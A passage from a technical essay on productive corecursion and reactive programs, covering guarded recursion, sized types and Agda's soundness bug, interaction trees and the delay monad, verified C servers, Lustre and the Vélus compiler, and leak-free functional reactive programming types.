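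It is also the only one. Suppose b is another member with b = f(next(b)). At level 1, next(b) is ⋆, so b₁ = f₁(⋆) = a₁. At level 2, next(b) is b₁, so b₂ = f₂(b₁) = f₂(a₁) = a₂, and so on at every level. The type ▷GStream → GStream thus expresses the condition that users of Charguéraud's method have to prove for each definition.

The model also shows why fix can't prove a false statement. The type of proofs of a false statement is empty, so all its sets are empty. But the first set of ▷A always contains ⋆, even if A is empty, and there is no function from a set with an element to an empty set. So if A is empty, there is no f of type ▷A → A for fix to take as its argument.

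*A Metric Model of Lambda Calculus with Guarded Recursion* (Birkedal et al., 2010) uses distances instead of sets of approximations. Two streams are closer the longer they agree. For instance, their distance can be 1/2ⁿ if they first differ after n elements. The modality ▷ halves all distances, so a function from ▷A to A produces outputs at most half as far apart as its inputs are in A. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a function has exactly one fixed point.

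### Löb induction

If A is a proposition instead of a type of streams, the rule for fix becomes a proof principle, Löb induction:

if ▷P implies P, then P.

Löb induction allows one to prove P by assuming that P holds one step later. In the model, a proposition holds or fails at each level. ▷P holds at level 1 automatically, and at level n + 1 if P holds at level n. So "▷P implies P" means that P holds at level 1, and at level n + 1 whenever it holds at level n. Löb induction is therefore ordinary induction on the number of steps, without mentioning the number.

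As an example, take the proof that from(0), where from(n) = n : from(n + 1), satisfies the equation for s₁. The main step is the claim that, for every n,

map(+1, from(n)) = from(n + 1).

Löb induction proves that map(+1, from(n)) = from(n + 1) for every n. It lets us assume that the equation holds one step later. The left side is n + 1 followed by map(+1, from(n + 1)), and the right side is n + 1 followed by from(n + 2). The first elements are equal. The tails need to be equal only one step later, which is the assumption for n + 1.

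So from(0) = 0 : from(1) = 0 : map(+1, from(0)). The same equation defines s₁ and has only one solution, so from(0) = s₁. This proof doesn't use bisimulation. Clouston and colleagues offer Löb induction as an alternative to bisimulation arguments and use it to reason about streams defined by equations on the head and tail.

The rule also blocks the previous section's circular proof relating 0, 0, 0, … to 0, 1, 2, …, which takes its second part from itself. Under fix, that part is available only after two steps, but the proof requires it after one.

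### Sized types

Sized types are an older way to record productivity in types. Bizjak and Møgelberg trace them to a 1996 paper by Hughes and colleagues. A size on a codata type limits how deep a program may observe a value, so a Stream(i) may be observed to depth i. The tail of a Stream(i) is a Stream(j) for any j smaller than i. A corecursive definition at size i may refer to itself only at smaller sizes. Complete streams have size ∞.

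To define s₁ = 0 : map(+1, s₁), the programmer gives map, for a given f, the type Stream(i) → Stream(i) for every size i. Defining s₁ at size i requires a tail of size j for each j below i. The definition can use s₁ itself at size j, and map preserves sizes, so map(+1, s₁) has size j and the type checker accepts the definition.

The definition `s = 0 : tail(s)` fails because the expression after the constructor must have size j, but `s` is available at size j and its tail only at sizes below j. In `s₃ = 0 : 1 : tail(s₃)`, the second constructor lowers the required size again, so the definition passes. The function `even` needs a complete stream as input, so its type is `Stream(∞) → Stream(i)`.

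Sized types and guarded recursion agree on these examples. With sizes, the programmer writes ordinary function calls without next or ⊛, and the annotations go into the types. Sizes also work for data, where they give an upper bound on the depth of a value. The type of a function that splits a list can then record that the pieces are no longer than the list, the kind of information Coq's termination check lacked for merge sort. Atkey and McBride see locality as the advantage of clocks. Once a stream is defined, quantifying over the clock hides it, so the stream's type doesn't show how the program built it.

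### The inconsistency in Agda

Agda implemented sized types, and its version allows users to prove false statements. Sized definitions are sound only if sizes can't decrease forever, because otherwise a definition that always refers to itself at a smaller size may never get anywhere. Palombi and Sterling point out that Agda relies on this while also treating ∞ as smaller than itself. The choice is convenient, because it makes the tail of a complete stream complete again. But it allows an endless descent from ∞ to ∞, and a contradiction follows:

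1. Call a size grounded if every smaller size is grounded, and make this a data type. A proof that i is grounded then has, as its parts, proofs that the smaller sizes are grounded.
2. Prove that every size is grounded. The proof for i calls itself only at smaller sizes, so Agda accepts it.
3. In particular, ∞ is grounded. Since ∞ is smaller than ∞, one part of any proof of this is another proof that ∞ is grounded.
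4. Define a function that takes a proof that ∞ is grounded and claims to return a proof of False, by calling itself on that part. The part is a smaller piece of the input, so the termination check accepts the function.
5. Apply the function to the proof from step 3.

A related fault had appeared earlier in MiniAgda, an experimental language with sized types. MiniAgda's *Coinductive records are also treated as inductive by termination checker* (2014) concerns a type whose members each contain only another member of the same type. This type has a member when treated as codata but is empty when treated as data. The checker allowed both treatments at once, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

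Agda's `--safe` option is meant to switch off every feature that could lead to inconsistency, but for some years it still allowed sized types. In April 2020 a user asked on Agda's mailing list whether sized types made Agda inconsistent even with this option. Pitts (2020) replied in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)* that they did, and attached an example. That October Danielsson (2020) wrote in *nontermination and Sized types* that a fix might be possible but that he knew of nobody working on one. He expected the developers to make sized types incompatible with `--safe`. Later that month, in *any known proof of ⊥ that does not syntactically use ∞*, Cockx (2020) went through the known proofs of false statements. Only one didn't seem to involve the infinite size, and it no longer appeared to work in the development version.

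Neither sized types nor the guardedness check has been on by default since Agda 2.6.2, whose release notes cite several known soundness issues. The current documentation of Agda's safe mode still lists `--sized-types` among the excluded options, because the feature "lacks some checks that rule out improper, inconsistent uses of sizes". Palombi and Sterling consider it unclear whether many sized Agda programs would survive removing the rule that ∞ is smaller than itself. A gatekeeper built on Agda should therefore reject programs that use sized types, including sound ones.

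### Implementations and their cost

Agda 2.6.2 also added the `--guarded` option, which provides the later modality inside Cubical Agda, a variant of Agda in which programs can compute with proofs of equality. According to Agda's *Guarded Type Theory*, the option builds on a 2019 paper by Rasmus Møgelberg and Niccolò Veltri. The option replaces next and ⊛ with ticks, each of which represents the passing of one step. A value of type ▷A becomes a function that takes a tick and returns an A. The type checker restricts which ticks a program may apply a value to, so that the program can't use one tick for two steps.

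The manual page on this option is only a few paragraphs long and marked as a stub. According to the page, the implementation currently allows something more general than the published theory, in preparation for a later system with clocks. Anyone using the option to verify code would have to trust that the extra generality is harmless.

Researchers have used guarded recursion for substantial proofs. In *Abstracting Denotational Interpreters*, Graf, Peyton Jones and Keidel (2024) wrote an interpreter for a small functional language that outputs a trace of each program's execution, which is infinite if the program runs forever. By embedding the interpreter in Guarded Cubical Agda, they proved that two versions of it produce a trace for every program, including those that never finish. Palombi and Sterling note that guarded recursion is also the mathematical basis of Iris, a logic for verifying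 concurrent programs.

A proof assistant also needs its type checker to finish. *The clocks they are adjunctions* reports that clocked type theory, a dependent type theory with clocks and ticks, has decidable type checking, so a checker can always determine whether a program has a given type. This is consistent with productivity being undecidable in general, because the type system accepts only some productive programs.

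The burden of guarded recursion on programmers is mostly annotation. They have to write fix, next and ⊛, or the corresponding ticks, and mark where a program passes from a clock to a finished value. In some calculi, programmers omit these annotations and the type checker infers where they belong. Clouston and colleagues found that the vast majority of definitions needed little ingenuity, because one adds the operations wherever the types require them, though they describe two exceptions.

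One is a definition of the Thue–Morse sequence,

T = 0 : tail(h(T)),

where h replaces each 0 by 0, 1 and each 1 by 1, 0. The definition is productive because h outputs two elements for each one it reads, so that one is left after tail removes the other. But h needs an element before it can output anything, so its type is GStream → GStream, which doesn't record the surplus. The programmer can fix this by unfolding the definition once, to T = 0 : 1 : h(tail(h(T))), which passes.

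The other is the Fibonacci word, which has the same form but uses a function that replaces each 0 with the pair 0, 1 and each 1 with a single 0. The definition is productive if it starts with 0 and gets stuck if it starts with 1. Since 0 and 1 have the same type, no type of this kind can distinguish the two definitions. Unfolding the definition once works here too.

The prime sieve is harder to repair, because the programmer would still have to prove Bertrand's postulate and use it to bound the search for the next prime.

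Programmers who don't want to write annotations can still use the guardedness check. Agda 2.9.0, from the second half of 2026, improves termination checking for copatterns.

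## Interactive programs as infinite trees

The type Server describes a program that only answers requests. A real server also accepts connections, reads files and checks the clock. A total language has no commands for these actions, because its functions only compute results from their inputs. But a function can compute a description of the program's next action, which a program in an ordinary language can then carry out.

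### Requests, answers and a runtime

An interactive program can be represented as a tree. Each node contains a request to the outside world, such as "read a number" or "print 5", and has one branch for every possible answer. The program continues along the branch for the answer it receives. A request like "print 5" has only one branch, because its only possible answer is a dummy value confirming the printing. Other requests can have infinitely many possible answers, so a node stores its branches as a function from answers to trees, called the continuation. McBride's Punter is a tree of this kind in which every request is a question.

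A separate program, the runtime, executes the tree. It computes the root, performs the request, applies the continuation to the answer and repeats this with the resulting tree. A server's tree is infinite, so the runtime's loop never ends, and programmers write the runtime in a language that isn't total. The program in the total language only has to produce one node at a time, and productivity ensures that each node takes finitely many steps.

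Peter Hancock and Anton Setzer brought this idea into type theory in 2000, inspired by how Haskell handles input and output. *Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski and colleagues, 2019) describes their work as the earliest on mixing effects with type theory. Hancock and Setzer's trees have no node for internal computation, so every node gives the runtime something to act on, and a productive tree can't leave it waiting forever. But programmers can't use general recursion, meaning loops and recursive calls without a proof that they end.

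### The three kinds of node

Xia and colleagues added a node for internal computation. Their Coq library defines an interaction tree as codata with three kinds of node:

- **Ret(v)**, a return: the program ends with the result v.
- **Tau(t)**, a silent step: the program computes something internally and continues as t.
- **Vis(e, k)**, a visible event: the program makes the request e and continues as k(a) if the answer is a.

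The type has two parameters. One lists the possible requests and the type of answer to each, and the other is the type of the final result. A program that never returns can have an empty result type.

The counting server needs two requests. Receive asks for the next message from a client, and Send(n) sends the number n and expects only a dummy answer. The server is

count(n) = Vis(Receive, r ↦ Vis(Send(n + 1), _ ↦ count(n + 1))).

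Rocq's guardedness check accepts this definition, because the self-reference appears only inside the continuations of two constructors.

The type Server requires a reply to every request, but the type of interaction trees doesn't. A program that receives messages forever without sending anything, deaf = Vis(Receive, r ↦ deaf), is a well-typed, productive tree. So is the deadlocking server from the first section, which reads two requests before its first reply. A programmer can exclude both by merging sending and receiving into one operation, Reply(n), which sends n and waits for the next message, much as a Punter does.

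To run a tree, Xia and colleagues translate it into OCaml, an ordinary functional language, and connect it to a runtime of a few lines. The runtime stops at a return, moves on at a silent step, reads a number from the keyboard at an input request, and prints a number at an output request. Nobody has verified this runtime. The translated code no longer records which type of answer each request expects, so a runtime that supplies the wrong type could crash the program even though OCaml's type checker accepted it.

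The separation lets the same tree run on different runtimes. Xia and colleagues specify web servers as interaction trees and test real servers, such as Apache, against these specifications over a network.

### Why silent steps let a frozen program pass

Silent steps make loops easy to write. The library's function iter(body, a) runs the loop body on the current state a. If the body returns a final result b, the loop ends with Ret(b). If it returns a new state a′, the loop continues as Tau(iter(body, a′)).

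The Tau is a constructor, so it guards the self-reference. Rocq checks iter once, and afterwards any loop defined with it only has to type-check. This removes the difficulties of the earlier sections. A filter can take a silent step whenever it discards an element. A program that lists the primes can search for each new prime in a loop without its author having to prove that another prime exists.

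The altered counting server, which freezes on its fourth request, becomes acceptable for the same reason. Its hopeless search is search(0), where

search(k) = Ret(k) if k is both even and odd, and Tau(search(k + 1)) otherwise.

Since search(0) never finds its number, it is an endless series of silent steps. The simplest tree of this kind is the silent loop,

spin = Tau(spin).

Both are productive, because each further node takes finitely many steps to compute. But every node is a silent step, so the runtime computes node after node without finding a request to perform, and from outside, the server has stopped responding. The guardedness check now ensures only that the runtime eventually gets the next node, which may have no visible effect.

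Xia and colleagues included the silent loop because they wanted to describe what programs in ordinary languages do, and some of those programs run forever without producing anything. Without a tree for such a program, they couldn't use the library to state that a compiler translates it correctly.

### The delay monad

Silent steps are older than interaction trees. In 2005 Venanzio Capretta proposed what people now call the delay monad, a type for computations that may never finish. It amounts to an interaction tree without visible events:

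Delay(A) = A + Delay(A).

A member of this type is either a result or a silent step followed by another member. The least solution contains every result preceded by some finite number of silent steps. The greatest solution, which Capretta used, adds only spin, which takes silent steps forever.

The Collatz procedure then becomes a legal definition:

reach(1) = Ret(1)

reach(m) = Tau(reach(m/2)) if m is even

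reach(m) = Tau(reach(3m + 1)) if m is odd and greater than 1.

Rocq accepts this definition although nobody knows whether reach(m) returns for every m above 0. That question is still open, but it is now about the function's values and no longer prevents us from defining the function.

Capretta's type can represent every computation a Turing machine can carry out. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, by which a total language can't define its own interpreter, because a program of this type need not return a result. Let run(n, x) simulate the n-th Turing machine on the input x, taking one silent step for each step of the machine. A total language can define run because each simulated step terminates. Now let d(n) be the program that carries out run(n, n) and adds one to the result. Some Turing machine, say the k-th, also computes d. If d(k) returned a number v, then run(k, k) would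 also return v, and d(k) would return v + 1. So d(k) is a silent loop, which is a member of Delay and not a function outside the language.

A function's type also shows whether it is guaranteed to return. A function that returns a Number always does, while one that returns a Delay(Number) may not.

### General recursion as a request

McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* takes another route to the same goal by treating a recursive call as a request to the outside world. Suppose a program is to count how many steps the Collatz procedure takes to get from m to 1. Write next(m) for the number that follows m, and let the request Call(m) expect a number as its answer. The program is

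body(1) = Ret(0)

body(m) = Vis(Call(next(m)), a ↦ Ret(a + 1)) for any other m.

This definition describes a call and what to do with the answer, but leaves making the call to whatever interprets the tree, so it isn't recursive. McBride's trees are data, so one activation of the function can make only finitely many calls before it returns, but those calls may lead to further calls without end.

McBride gave two ways to interpret such a tree. One runs it for a fixed number of steps, usually called fuel, and gives up when the fuel runs out. The other translates the tree into Capretta's delay monad, so the computation may run forever. Xia and colleagues use McBride's technique in their library and extend it to functions that make other requests. Their example is the Ackermann function, which uses the result of one recursive call as an argument to another. The definition requires no proof that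 the arguments shrink.

### Proving that a program responds

Since the type of interaction trees doesn't exclude a frozen server, the author has to prove that a particular server isn't frozen. The library's main tool for this is a form of bisimulation that disregards silent steps as long as there are finitely many in a row. It relates two trees by four rules:

1. Ret(v) is related to Ret(v).
2. Vis(e, k) is related to Vis(e, k′) if k(a) and k′(a) are related for every answer a.
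3. Tau(t) is related to Tau(t′) if t and t′ are related.
4. Tau(t) is related to t′ if t and t′ are related, and likewise with the silent step on the other side.

A proof may use rules 2 and 3 forever, but it may use rule 4 only finitely many times in a row. Without this limit, spin would be related to every tree, because a proof could keep removing silent steps from spin and never compare it with the other tree.

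Refinement is a weaker relation between trees, defined using traces. A trace is a finite record of the requests a program has made and the answers it has received so far. One tree refines another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second. The silent loop has only the empty trace, which every tree has, so it refines every tree. Xia and colleagues proved that two trees are equivalent by the four rules if and only if each refines the other.

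Comparing some servers with count(0) shows the difference:

| Server | Passes the guardedness check | Refines count(0) | Equivalent to count(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes a silent step before each reply | yes | yes | yes |
| freezes on its fourth request | yes | yes | no |
| spin | yes | yes | no |
| replies 7 to every request | yes | no | no |

Refinement is a safety property, so it rules out wrong replies but not missing ones. Proving a server equivalent to a tree that always reaches its next request rules out both, but each server needs its own proof.

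The same equivalence matters for compilers, because a compiler could turn a responsive program into one that hangs. Xia and colleagues verified a compiler from a small imperative language to a simple assembly language, proving that the compiled program runs forever if and only if the original does. Their proof uses ordinary induction on the structure of the program, because the library handles the coinductive reasoning internally.

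Some programs respond only if their environment sends suitable input. Xia and colleagues define a program that keeps asking for a number until it receives 9 and then stops. Proving that it runs forever if nobody sends a 9 requires a description of the environment. Several verification projects represent the environment as codata too, using a function that takes a request and returns an answer and a new environment, as in the type Server. CompCert, a verified C compiler, models the world outside a program in roughly this way.

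### A type that excludes silence

Neil Ghani, Peter Hancock and Dirk Pattinson studied a type of programs that always produce their next output. Their stream processors read elements of type A and write elements of type B. The type is

νX.μY.(B × X) + (A → Y).

Here ν stands for the greatest solution and μ for the least. A processor either writes an element and continues as a member of X, or reads an element and continues as a member of Y. It may write forever because X is a greatest solution, but it may read only finitely many times before its next write because Y is a least solution.

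Every member y of the inner type reaches a write after finitely many reads, whatever the input stream. The proof is by induction on how y was built. If y is a write, it needs no reads. If y reads an element a, it continues as some smaller member y′. By the induction hypothesis, y′ reaches a write after some finite number k of reads, so y reaches it after k + 1. The type therefore has no member that only reads.

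The stream processor in Agda's manual, which appeared earlier with the guardedness check, has this type. The counting server belongs to it as well:

count(n) = read(r ↦ write(n + 1, count(n + 1))).

Reversing the order of μ and ν changes the meaning. In μY.νX.(B × X) + (A → Y), the reads belong to the outer least solution, so a processor can read only finitely many times in total. The counting server does not have this type.

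Ghani, Hancock and Pattinson's processors can represent every continuous function from streams to streams, meaning every function for which each finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input. But the type doesn't limit how long a write may take or enforce fairness between reading and writing. A processor may read a number n, read n more elements and then write their sum, so the client who sends n determines the delay. It may also read two requests before its first reply, or write forever without reading anything.

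The same nesting works for interaction trees. If a visible event leads to a member of X and a silent step only to a member of Y, a program can take only finitely many silent steps before it returns or makes a request. Taking n silent steps and then making a request carries the same information as the number n paired with the request. The altered counting server doesn't fit this type, because its search never ends and so its programmer has no number of steps to supply. The programmer of the prime lister would again have to prove that the next prime exists. The type therefore excludes frozen programs, but programmers have to supply the termination proofs that silent steps allowed them to omit.

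### Verified servers

In *From C to Interaction Trees*, Koh, Li and colleagues (2018) verified a networked server written in C. To their knowledge, this was the first proof of functional correctness for such a server. The server stores one message, which a client receives in exchange for a new message of fixed length. The specification is an interaction tree for an idealised server that deals with one client at a time, while the C program handles many clients at once and collects partial messages in buffers.

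The theorem is that clients on the network can observe only behaviour that the idealised server could have produced, allowing for message delays and reordering by the network. The server therefore never replies to an incomplete message, never invents a reply and never gives two clients the same stored message if it received that message only once.

A second interaction tree, between the C program and the specification, splits the proof into two parts. This tree handles many clients, as the C program does, but it is a functional program in Coq.

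In the first part, Koh and colleagues used the Verified Software Toolchain, a logic for proving properties of C programs. They added an assertion, ITree(t), which limits the program's future network behaviour to what the tree t allows. The program may call recv, the operating system's function for receiving data, only if the tree allows a receive request as its next event. If the call returns a message m, it uses up that event and the assertion becomes ITree(k(m)), where k is the continuation of the request. The assertion stays the same if the call fails or while the program computes without using the network.

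In the second part, Koh and colleagues showed that the intermediate tree behaves like the idealised server. The proof matches their steps at just two points in the program, where the server accepts a connection and where it has received a complete message and swaps it with the stored one.

The result depends on several things that Koh and colleagues didn't prove:

- Coq and some standard axioms have to be sound.
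- Their axioms about the operating system's socket functions, which programs use to communicate over a network, have to be true. They had partly connected the axiom for recv to the specification of CertiKOS, a verified operating system, but not the axioms for the other functions.
- The code that implements TCP, the protocol that carries the messages, has to be correct. CertiKOS had no verified version of it.

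Koh and colleagues don't say how long the proof is, but they write that its scale forced them to debug and speed up the toolchain's automation.

The theorem also allows the server to stop at any point, because a network may lose every packet after some moment, and a client can't tell this from a stopped server. The specification therefore has no liveness requirement, and a server that never replied would satisfy it. This made one bug hard to find when Koh and colleagues evaluated their tests by planting 12 typical bugs in the C code. Random testing found 11 of them with the first or second test. The other bug changed the value that recv returned and sometimes made the server stop replying. Since silence doesn't violate the specification, the tester discarded up to 3,000 test cases and sometimes ran for five minutes before it found the bug.

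Silent steps distinguish a program that has finished from one that computes forever, so they might make it possible to prove liveness, but Koh and colleagues note that their logic for C doesn't support such proofs. They contrast their work with the IronFleet project, which proved liveness properties of distributed systems. A tool translates IronFleet's programs from a language designed for verification into C#, so users have to trust the translator and the C# compiler.

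Zhang, Honoré and colleagues extended the approach to a more realistic server in *Verifying an HTTP Key-Value Server with Interaction Trees and VST* (2021). The server stores values under keys and communicates through a subset of HTTP. The project also produced a verified C library of 34 string functions, half of them from the POSIX standard. For the socket functions that the server uses, Zhang and colleagues proved a refinement between the specifications for application programs and those for the CertiKOS kernel, which Koh and colleagues had left unfinished.

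### Robot controllers in Isabelle

Simon Foster, Chung-Kil Hur and Jim Woodcock built a version of interaction trees for Isabelle in 2021. Kangfeng Ye, Foster and Woodcock then applied it to RoboChart, a language for modelling robot controllers as state machines. They defined the behaviour of a RoboChart model as an interaction tree and used Isabelle to generate a Haskell program that simulates the model. One of their models controls a robot that detects chemicals.

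They also used a model checker, a tool that automatically explores a system's possible states, to confirm that RoboChart's existing definition allows the simulated runs. The check covers only the runs they chose, so it doesn't prove that a controller always responds. The simulation also relies on Isabelle's code generator and the Haskell compiler.

### Trees without silent steps

*Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* (Nowak and Rusu, September 2026) presents interaction trees that need no silent steps, which Nowak and Rusu regard as an artificial addition to satisfy Rocq's productivity checker. They build their trees without Rocq's codata, starting from finite trees, which are data, and adding a special tree ⊥, meaning "nothing known yet". One tree is below another if replacing some occurrences of ⊥ in the first gives the second. They then add a limit for every consistent family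 of finite trees, and these limits include the infinite trees.

A loop is the limit of its approximations. Approximation 0 is ⊥, and approximation i + 1 carries out one round and then continues as approximation i. For the counting server, the approximations are larger and larger initial parts of its tree. For the silent loop, every approximation is ⊥, so the limit is also ⊥.

Proofs become simpler because trees that behave alike are equal in Rocq's built-in sense. For instance, Nowak and Rusu prove as an equation the sequencing law that running a program and then returning its result is the same as running the program. They write that in the earlier library such laws hold only if one ignores silent steps. Xia and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that the laws hold between trees of exactly the same shape, but that relation still isn't Rocq's built-in equality.

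Nowak and Rusu demonstrate their method on two programs for the Collatz procedure, also known as the Syracuse problem. One has a single loop, and the other has an inner loop that halves a number until it is odd. They prove the programs equivalent without knowing whether either always stops. If the starting number is 0, both programs run forever, so both are ⊥. For any other number, they match the approximations of one program with those of the other and compare them by ordinary induction on the number of rounds. Equivalent approximations have equivalent limits, so the programs either both stop with the result 1 or both run forever.

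But ⊥ belongs to every type of interaction tree, so a frozen server still has the same type as a working one. Removing silent steps changes only how the type represents a silent loop, and the programmer still has to prove that a given server never becomes ⊥. The definitions are also further from executable code. To combine two programs, Nowak and Rusu's definition first determines whether the first program is ⊥, a result or a request. No algorithm can do this for every program, because it would have to recognise loops that never end.

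Ordinary interaction trees can't easily represent requests that involve other programs, such as a request to store a program in memory. *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) extends them to such requests by defining the trees with the guarded recursion described in the previous section.

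## Response time, memory and fairness

Suppose the author of a server has proved that it never freezes, so each reply comes after finitely many steps. The server can still fail its users. The following four variants of the counting server are all productive:

- The slow server counts down from 10¹⁰⁰ before each reply. At a billion steps per second, the first reply takes more than 10⁸³ years.
- The log server from the earlier proof by coinduction uses more memory with each request, because it stores them all.
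- The biased server has two clients, A and B, and answers B only when no request from A is waiting. If A sends requests fast enough, B never gets a reply.
- The constant server immediately replies 7 to every request.

The slow server and the log server send the same replies as count(0), so by the coinduction principle all three are the same member of the type Server, and no property of members of that type can distinguish them. To rule out slowness or growing memory, a checker has to examine the program's text or how a machine runs it. A theorem about behaviour can rule out starving a client or sending wrong replies, because both are visible in the behaviour.

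The definition of productivity assumes unlimited memory, so a server that satisfies it will still eventually stop if its memory use keeps growing. Bahr (2025), in *Simple Modal Types for Functional Reactive Programming*, warns that reactive programs that keep their inputs indefinitely will slow to a halt.

### One reaction per tick

Synchronous languages restrict programs so tightly that a compiler can limit both response time and memory use. The best known is Lustre, which dates from the 1980s and is used for systems such as embedded controllers and railway signals. Lustre treats time as a sequence of ticks. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) explains that programs read their inputs at the start of each period, under the synchronous hypothesis. This hypothesis treats each reaction as instantaneous, which is safe if every reaction finishes before the next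 tick.

A Lustre program consists of nodes, and a node is a set of equations between streams. The counting server needs one equation:

n = (0 fby n) + (1 if a request arrived at this tick, otherwise 0).

The expression "0 fby n", read as "0 followed by n", equals 0 at the first tick and the previous value of n at every later tick. If n counts requests and they arrive at ticks 1, 2 and 4, its values at the first four ticks are 1, 2, 2 and 3.

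The compiler then runs a causality check, which rejects the program if any stream's current value depends on itself, directly or through other streams. The equation n = n + 1 fails because n needs its own current value, while n = 0 fby (n + 1) passes because fby supplies the value from the tick before. The second equation defines the stream s₁ = 0 : map(+1, s₁), which Rocq's guardedness check rejects. Lustre can accept it because addition always reads one element from each input and outputs one element in the same tick.

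The causality check also rejects some harmless programs. Take the equations

x = 0 if c, otherwise y

y = x if c, otherwise 0.

At any tick, only one of them depends on the other, so both values are always 0, but a check that ignores the value of c finds a cycle.

Memory use is easy to calculate, because only fby carries information from one tick to the next. The compiler reserves a fixed number of memory cells for each fby, and the counting server stores only one number. The log server cannot be written in this style, because its log has no maximum length.

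The compiler orders the equations so that the program computes each value before using it, and the program runs through them once per tick. Every loop has a maximum length that doesn't depend on the data, so the number of instructions per tick is bounded. Engineers use a separate analysis to check that the worst-case running time on their processor is shorter than a tick. The reply then has a deadline, so the requirement to reply is a safety property.

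The server that searches for a number that is both even and odd can't freeze under these rules. It can test one candidate per tick, but it must output something at every tick, such as "not found yet", so the client keeps getting messages on time but never gets the number.

### From Lustre to machine code

These guarantees apply to the Lustre program, and a faulty compiler could produce code that lacks them. Scade, a commercial compiler for a Lustre-like language, is qualified under the aviation standard DO-331, so engineers may use it for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Qualification assesses how a company developed and tested a tool and doesn't require a mathematical proof that the tool is correct.

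The Vélus compiler comes with such a proof. According to *The CoCompiler* (2025), it connects to CompCert, the verified C compiler, and the whole chain works as follows:

1. Vélus rewrites the program into a simpler form of Lustre.
2. It replaces the equations on streams by transitions between states.
3. It turns each node into a class with its own memory and two methods, reset and step. For the counting server, reset stores 0, and step adds 1 if a request has arrived, stores the result and returns it.
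4. It translates the classes into Clight, a subset of C, and CompCert translates the Clight code into assembly.

The developers of Vélus proved in Coq that each translation preserves the program's meaning. The final theorem relates the behaviour of a Lustre node to that of the generated assembly. They did this work once, so users have nothing to prove about compilation. The theorem covers the values a program outputs but not the time the processor takes, so the timing analysis is still necessary.

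This approach takes a lot of work to copy. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) considers doing the same for Copilot, a language for monitoring programs as they run. Copilot's core is very similar to Lustre's, but the report describes adapting Vélus as "non-trivial" and says a new verified compiler would also take considerable resources.

### What synchronous languages give up

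*Higher-Order Functional Reactive Programming without Spacetime Leaks* (Krishnaswami, 2013) describes synchronous programs as fixed networks of nodes, each of which reads and writes a known number of simple values at each tick. A program can't add nodes while it runs. This is a problem for a graphical program, for example, where each window might need its own small network and users open and close windows at any time. A synchronous server likewise needs a limit on the number of clients and on the length of each client's queue, and it has to drop or refuse anything over those limits.

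Even the counting server can't run correctly forever in a fixed amount of memory, because its count keeps growing. If the compiler stores the count as a signed 32-bit integer and a request arrives every millisecond, the count overflows after about 25 days. From then on the replies are wrong, though they arrive as quickly as before.

Languages with fewer restrictions need other checks. In ReactiveML, threads take turns, and each must hand over control voluntarily, so a thread that doesn't can block all the others. In *Reactivity of Cooperative Systems*, Mandel and Pasteur (2014) developed an automatic analysis of whether such programs stay reactive, which checks a simplified description of each program's behaviour. They aimed to keep the analysis simple enough for programmers but precise on typical programs.

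### Types that prevent memory leaks

Functional reactive programming, which Conal Elliott and Paul Hudak introduced in the 1990s, treats time-varying values, called signals, as ordinary values. A program can pass a signal to a function, put signals inside other signals and create new ones as it runs. This flexibility makes it easy to fill memory by accident. Krishnaswami's example is a function that takes a stream of numbers and outputs that whole stream at every tick:

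constant(s) = s : constant(s).

A program that takes a stream of numbers s and outputs s itself at every tick is productive and passes Rocq's guardedness check. But the numbers in s arrive one per tick, and the output at tick 1,000 is still the stream from its first number onwards. The program therefore has to keep every number that has arrived, so it needs more memory at every tick.

Guarded recursion also allows this function. Its rule for next turns any A into a ▷A, so a program can carry any value into the next step, including a stream whose past keeps growing.

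In Krishnaswami's remedy, the system deletes every stored value more than one tick old as the program runs. The type checker ensures that no program tries to use a deleted value. It labels each variable as available now, available later or stable, and a delayed part of a program may use only the later and stable ones. Unlike streams, numbers and truth values are stable, because they are the same at every tick.

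In the definition of constant, the recursive call belongs to the delayed part, and it uses s, which is available now. The programmer could try to convert s into a stable value, but the conversion works only for types such as numbers. The checker reports a type error, and the function never runs. A function for running totals passes:

sum(t, x : rest) = (t + x) : sum(t + x, rest).

Its delayed part uses the number `t + x`, which is stable, and `rest`, which arrives at the next tick anyway. The counting server passes for the same reason.

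The types still allow programs whose memory use grows. Krishnaswami shows that a programmer can still write `constant` by copying each number into a buffer at every tick. This version type-checks and uses more and more memory, but the buffering is now visible in the code. He allows this because many useful programs need to remember some of their past, for instance to compute a moving average. The types also don't exclude the same kind of leak in a server that deliberately keeps a growing log.

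An earlier system by Krishnaswami and colleagues limited memory precisely by making a program use up a permission each time it allocated a stream value. A program's type therefore included the exact size of its network, so small rearrangements of the code forced large changes to the types. The 2013 system records only whether a function may allocate.

It also prevents work from piling up. In a lazy language, which postpones calculations until somebody needs the result, a counting server might store 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on instead of the total. If nobody looks at the count for a million requests, the next look requires a million additions. Krishnaswami's programs avoid this by computing each element at its own tick. This doesn't limit how long one tick may take, so the slow server would still pass.

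Patrick Bahr, Rasmus Møgelberg and others have since developed this approach. *Simply RaTT* (2019) is a calculus that, like Krishnaswami's, has one type former for data available at the next step and another for stable data. *Modal FRP for all* presents Rattus, a practical language with simpler rules. In both, the whole program follows one clock, which doesn't suit a graphical interface, where key presses and timers occur independently. In 2023 Bahr and Møgelberg attached a separate clock to each delayed value, so that a signal can wait for a particular kind of event.

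Bahr's 2025 language, Rizzo, keeps these separate clocks but removes the type former for stable data. A signal in Rizzo stores only its current value and the means to compute future values. A program can hold on to a signal indefinitely without keeping the signal's history, so the type checker no longer has to prevent it. Bahr proves that every program that passes the type checker is productive and causal and has no such leaks, and he formalised the proofs in Lean.

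### "Always, eventually a reply"

The biased server passes all the checks so far because it always has something to output. To exclude it, we must require that B always eventually gets a reply. "Always" corresponds to a greatest fixed point and "eventually" to a least fixed point. The simplest case is a server with one client.

Treat the server as a set of states with steps between them, where each step either sends a reply or does something else. For any set X of states, let Soon(X) be the least set that satisfies two rules:

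1. A state belongs to Soon(X) if its next step sends a reply and leads to a state in X.
2. A state belongs to Soon(X) if its next step does something else and every state it can lead to belongs to Soon(X).

Because Soon(X) is the least such set, a run can use rule 2 only finitely many times before it reaches a reply. Let Live be the greatest set X with X ⊆ Soon(X). From a state in Live, the server eventually replies and is then in Live again, so it replies infinitely often. In fixed-point notation, Live has the form νX.μY, like the type of stream processors, but it is a property of an existing program rather than a limit on which programs one can write.

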